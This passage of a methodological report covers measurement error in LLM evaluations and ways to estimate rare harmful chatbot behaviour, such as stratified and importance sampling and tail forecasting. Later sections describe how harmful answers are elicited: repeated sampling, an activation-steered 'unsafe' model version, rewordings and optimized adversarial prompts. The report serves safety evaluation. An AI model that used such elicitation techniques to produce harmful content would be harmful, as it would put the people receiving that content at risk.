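A grader adds error too. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) presents a framework called "total evaluation error" that estimates all these sources together. The table compares each source's share of the variance in the final score on two benchmarks. AILuminate tests whether answers are safe, and three models graded the answers. MMLU has multiple-choice questions with an answer key, so it needs no grader.

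| Source of variance | AILuminate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between graders | 43.8% | – |
| Graders disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% | – |
| Graders reacting differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% | – |
| Items within a category | 20.8% | 72.2% |

The best use of a budget depends on the task. On AILuminate, going from one grader and one version of the instructions to three of each cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five versions of the instructions and eight repeats would have cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduced the error by only another 5%. On MMLU, Messing's method allocated the budget to new questions until all 200 were used, then to reworded prompts. At larger budgets, adding reworded prompts roughly halved the error compared with stopping at 200 questions.

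These shares also depend on which variations the evaluator accepts. Messing left out one MMLU prompt that didn't ask for a letter, because it led to many cut-off answers. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

Ignoring variation among graders and their instructions becomes riskier as a sample grows. Using data from Chatbot Arena, Messing simulated 95% intervals based on one grader and one version of its instructions. With samples of 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the average result across all graders and instructions. The larger samples had narrowed each interval around the result for its one grader and version of the instructions.

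Averaging several graders doesn't remove a bias they share. For that, people have to label some of the answers. If the grader catches a share $q_1$ of the answers that show the behavior and correctly clears a share $q_0$ of those that don't, the corrected rate is

$$\hat\theta\;=\;\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1},$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of answers the grader flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this formula, which comes from medical testing. Suppose $q_1$ is 80%, $q_0$ is 95% and the true rate is 5%. The grader flags 8.75% of answers, and the formula turns this back into 5%.

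The human labels limit how accurate the correction can be. If the evaluator estimates $q_0$ from 200 answers that people have cleared, that estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points, which adds about 2 points of error to the corrected rate. Grading a million more answers by machine would not reduce that error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the formula also becomes unstable when the grader can barely tell good answers from bad ones, because the denominator is close to zero.

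The correction still matters when a machine grader agrees closely with people. In simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This may be because a precise grader adds so little noise that even a slight bias, such as one toward longer answers, looks like a significant difference between models. Arawjo's software uses a correction similar to the one described earlier for simulated users. It adjusts the machine's average by the difference between human and machine grades on a labeled sample, and requires at least 15 human labels.

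Researchers disagree about how many people should grade each answer. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were consistently more stable when one person rated each document than when two people rated half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item can make results more reproducible. Different measures may explain some of the conflict. Rating new answers usually improves a simple average more than rating the same answers again, but measuring how opinions about each answer are distributed requires many ratings of that answer.

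### Small samples

Miller's intervals extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, which works if the average is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The method fails if a behavior never appears in 20 answers, because the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

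In that case, the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, and a simple Bayesian calculation both give an upper limit of about 16%. Both methods performed well in the simulations. Bootstrapping, which estimates the error by resampling the data, did not perform well, and Arawjo also advises against it for fewer than 100 items. Miller's approach is still adequate for thousands of independent questions, as Bowyer and colleagues accept.

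The Wilson interval also assumes independent answers, so it doesn't account for clustering. The relevant sample size is the number of clusters, so 3,000 answers from ten users are a small sample. For clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave reliable intervals at every sample size they tried.

### From a pilot to a report

An evaluator rarely knows the variance components in advance but can estimate them from a small crossed study, then use the estimates to project the error of other designs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes this general approach, which psychologists developed for test scores and called generalizability theory. For a chatbot, it could take four steps.

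1. **Run a pilot.** Have 20 users ask the same 20 prompts twice each, for 800 answers. Send some of the answers to a second grader and to people.
2. **Estimate the components.** Let $V_e$ be the average variance between repeats, $V_u$ the variance of the users' averages and $V_p$ the variance of the prompts' averages. Let $V_c$ be the variance left in the averages for each user-prompt pair after removing the user and prompt effects. Then $\sigma_e^2=V_e$, $\sigma_{up}^2=V_c-V_e/R$, $\sigma_u^2=V_u-V_c/P$ and $\sigma_p^2=V_p-V_c/U$.
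3. **Allocate the budget.** Put the components and the real costs into the variance formula, and compare the designs that are practical. Include graders, and weeks if the study will last long enough for the chatbot to change. Keep a few repeats even if the formula favors none.
4. **Report the design with the result.** State whether the rate applies to these prompts or to a larger population. Give the numbers of users, prompts, repeats and graders, the estimated components, and a margin of error that accounts for clustering.

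The pilot's estimates will be rough. With the components used in this section, its estimate of the user component would have a standard error of about 0.005, half the true value. An evaluator might therefore estimate 0.005 or 0.015 instead of 0.010, and choose 31 or 18 answers per user instead of 22. Either choice would raise the final standard error by less than 0.02 points, so a rough pilot is good enough for this decision.

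None of these calculations measures the error caused by a poor sampling frame. In the earlier example of a log with too many health questions, the raw rate was 0.45 points too high. That error is about twice the standard error with 3,000 independent answers and about 20 times with 300,000. Only reweighting the log or finding a better one would reduce this error.

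## How can rare behavior be measured?

Suppose an evaluator grades 100,000 randomly chosen chatbot answers and finds no instance of a certain dangerous behavior. The measured rate is zero, but users may still encounter the behavior every day.

### What a clean sample rules out

If the true rate is $p$ and the answers are independent, the chance that $n$ answers contain no event is $(1-p)^n$. A common upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

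$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which holds when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. With 100,000 clean answers, the rate could still be 0.003%. People send language models billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). At a rate of 0.003%, one billion answers a day would include 30,000 bad ones.

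Measuring a rare rate takes even more data than ruling out a high one. An estimate based on 100 events has a margin of error of about 20%. If the rate is 0.002%, an evaluator would have to grade five million random answers to find 100 events.

Unfamiliar behaviors are even harder to measure, because someone has to notice them first. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would reliably detect a new kind of misbehavior once it had appeared ten times. With about 700,000 answers, they could therefore rule out only new kinds with rates above 0.00286%. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.0004% for a behavior that the grader was already checking for.

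### Sampling more where failures are likely

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the traffic into parts, samples the risky parts more heavily, and then weights each part's results by its share of real use. For example, if a filter that uses little compute flags 1% of a chatbot's traffic as risky, the evaluator can sample heavily from that 1% and give its results a weight of 1% in the overall estimate.

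| | Flagged | Not flagged | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| True rate of the behavior | 0.2% | 0.0001% | 0.0021% |
| Answers graded | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected events | 100 | 0.05 | about 100 |

A uniform sample of 100,000 answers would contain about two events. The stratified sample will probably contain about 100, all in the flagged part. The estimated rate would then be $0.01\times0.2\%+0.99\times0\%=0.002\%$.

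However, finding no events in 50,000 unflagged answers is consistent with a rate of 0.006% among such answers, three times the overall estimate. The results are equally consistent with a filter that catches 95% of failures and one that catches 25%. Oversampling has also raised the upper limit on the overall rate to about 0.008%, compared with about 0.006% for a uniform sample with two events.

To show that the unflagged traffic adds no more than a tenth of the estimate, the evaluator would need 1.5 million answers from it with no events. At the true rate, a sample that large would contain 1.5 events on average, so it would probably include at least one. The evaluator should therefore report the upper limit for the unflagged traffic alongside the estimate.

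The same correction works when every case has its own chance of selection, a method called importance sampling. If case $x$ makes up a share $p(x)$ of real use but the evaluator draws it with probability $q(x)$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta\;=\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ shows the behavior and 0 if not. In the example, flagged answers make up 50% of the sample but 1% of traffic, so each counts as 1/50 of an answer. Each unflagged answer counts as 1.98, and a single event among them would roughly double the estimate. That would happen in about one study in 20.

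Pinterest has used this method daily for over a year to measure what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company samples posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score. It adds a small constant to the score so that every post has some chance of selection. Otherwise, no weighting could correct for violations among posts that the risk model scored at zero. If the risk model becomes less accurate, the margin of error grows but the estimate remains unbiased. Pinterest keeps the rates confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

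### Making rare answers more common

A model that answers a prompt safely once may still give a harmful answer if it is sampled thousands of times. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to several open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it answered each request once at temperature 0. When it answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

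To avoid drawing so many answers, the researchers altered the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version. They sampled answers from that version and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If the unsafe version writes an answer 1% of the time and the original writes it 0.0001% of the time, the answer gets a weight of 1/10,000. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000.

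The method also showed how much wording matters for rare failures. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million, but for the most harmful of 25 rewordings it was 19%. Comparison runs of 10,000 answers could not verify the smallest estimates, but they confirmed that the rewordings with high estimates produced harmful answers sooner. The method requires access to a model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude.

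*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested importance sampling over prompts on small models, for outputs with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. It outperformed both ordinary sampling and a method that extrapolated from the models' internal activity. But if the search finds no prompt that produces the behavior, the estimate is zero. The formula also requires the natural probability of each prompt. Wu and Hilton knew these probabilities because they generated random strings of tokens, but nobody can calculate the probability that a user will write a particular message. An evaluator with a log of user messages can avoid this problem by choosing how often to draw each one.

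Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. They keep the prompts with the most severe results, generate variations of them, and repeat the process. If two rounds each keep the worst tenth, and 30% of the final set crosses the threshold for failure, the estimated probability is $0.1\times0.1\times0.3=0.3\%$. The method needs only a model's answers, and it worked for excessively long output from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But its prompts are artificial sequences of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results don't estimate rates in real use.

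### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small sample of prompts to forecast the worst cases in a much larger one. The method has five steps.

1. Draw a sample of prompts, for example 1,000.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that an answer to it shows the behavior. Jones and colleagues usually calculated this from the model's token probabilities, which can reveal a tiny risk without any actual failure.
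3. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
4. Rank the scores and estimate the share of prompts $S(\psi)$ that exceed each one. About 1 in 1,000 prompts should exceed the highest score, 2 in 1,000 the next, and so on. Fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, to the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$. The score that one prompt in $n$ should exceed is $\psi_n=-(\ln n+b)/a$, which converts back to a probability of $e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$.

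The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. The table gives an invented example.

| One prompt in... | Has at least this elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Sample |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Sample |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. When they extrapolated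 from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

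The method assumes that live prompts come from the same distribution as the sample, that the line stays straight, and that the sample includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method can fail on real prompts. They took messages marked as toxic in WildChat, the public chat log, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested. In one set, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the larger sample had only about eight times as many prompts as the one used for the forecast.

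Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three causes. Chance variation in the highest scores tends to make forecasts slightly too high, a curved tail can make them too high or too low, and a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the sample makes them too low. In one experiment, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a sample of 44 usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. Fitting a better line to the 44 scores could not have solved this problem. Schwarzer and Niekum instead retrained the model to make its worst failures more predictable, which doesn't help an evaluator who must measure a product as it is.

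Angell and colleagues had more success using 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful requests to predict the worst cases among the rest. But their test was easier, because the second set was only about twice as large as the first and the random split put rewordings of the same request in both.

### When false alarms outnumber failures

A grader that rarely makes mistakes can still ruin an estimate of a rare behavior. Let $r$ be the share of real failures that it catches and $f$ the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. If $\theta$ is the true rate, the measured rate is

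$$\theta_L=r\theta+f(1-\theta).$$

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.002%, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers. The measured rate is then about 0.102%, about 50 times the true rate, and 98% of the flagged answers are false alarms. A formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* implies that this grader would overstate any true rate below about 1%.

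The correction formula in the previous section, which solves this equation for $\theta$, recovers 0.002% if the evaluator knows $f$ exactly. But an estimate of $f$ from 10,000 human-labeled good answers would have a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points, 16 times the rate being measured, so the corrected rate could easily be negative.

Having people check every flagged answer is better. In the stratified sample above, the grader would flag about 190 answers, of which 90 would be real failures. Reviewing them removes the false alarms without estimating $f$. Dobi and colleagues do something similar when Pinterest's measured rate jumps. They regrade the same posts and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting that the increase is real.

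Checking the flagged answers doesn't reveal the failures the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model graders for AI agents that handle transactions, found that a grader caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns. In one test it flagged nothing, so its output provided no signal for a correction. If a grader catches a share $r$ of failures and flags none of $n$ answers, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes $3/(rn)$. With $r$ at 20% and 100,000 answers, that limit is 0.015%.

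### Failures concentrated in a few users or long conversations

The rule of three also fails when answers to the same user resemble each other. Suppose the 100,000 clean answers came from 1,000 users with 100 answers each, and the behavior occurs only with certain users, in 10% of the answers they receive. The sample then shows that probably none of the 1,000 users was affected, but up to 0.3% of all users could still be affected. The overall rate could therefore be $0.3\%\times10\%=0.03\%$, ten times the limit for independent answers.

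Concentration also changes who is harmed. An overall rate of 0.002% could mean that every user has the same risk, or that one user in 10,000 gets the behavior in a fifth of their answers. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator with access to the logs can look at more answers from each user who had a bad one. These answers should not count toward the overall rate, because the evaluator selected them after finding a failure.

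Finding no failures in a uniform sample is also weak evidence about long conversations. If answers after the fiftieth message make up 1% of traffic, a uniform sample of 100,000 answers contains only about 1,000 of them. Even if none of those 1,000 are failures, the failure rate in long conversations could still be 0.3%. Stratifying the sample by conversation length is convenient because logs record length, so no classifier is needed to estimate it.

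Risk can also be spread too thinly across prompts for anyone to find a dangerous one. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 63%. Jones and colleagues found that total risk could be high even when no single prompt had a high elicitation probability.

### What adversarial prompts can show

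Evaluators often look for rare failures by writing or optimizing prompts to cause them. The share of these prompts that succeed can't be converted into a failure rate for real users, because nobody knows how often users send each one. Importance sampling can correct for oversampling only when the evaluator knows each prompt's probability both in real use and under the method used to generate the test prompts.

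Jones and colleagues point out that optimization can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss others by searching in the wrong place, much as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts missed extremist content.

Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of realistic questions that cause failures, rather than for individual prompts. An evaluator could then measure how common each category is in a log of messages, and test the model on a random sample from that category. If a category makes up 1 in 100,000 messages and the model fails on 30% of them, it contributes 0.0003 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Adding up these contributions, without counting any message twice, gives an estimated lower bound on that rate, because the search may have missed other categories.
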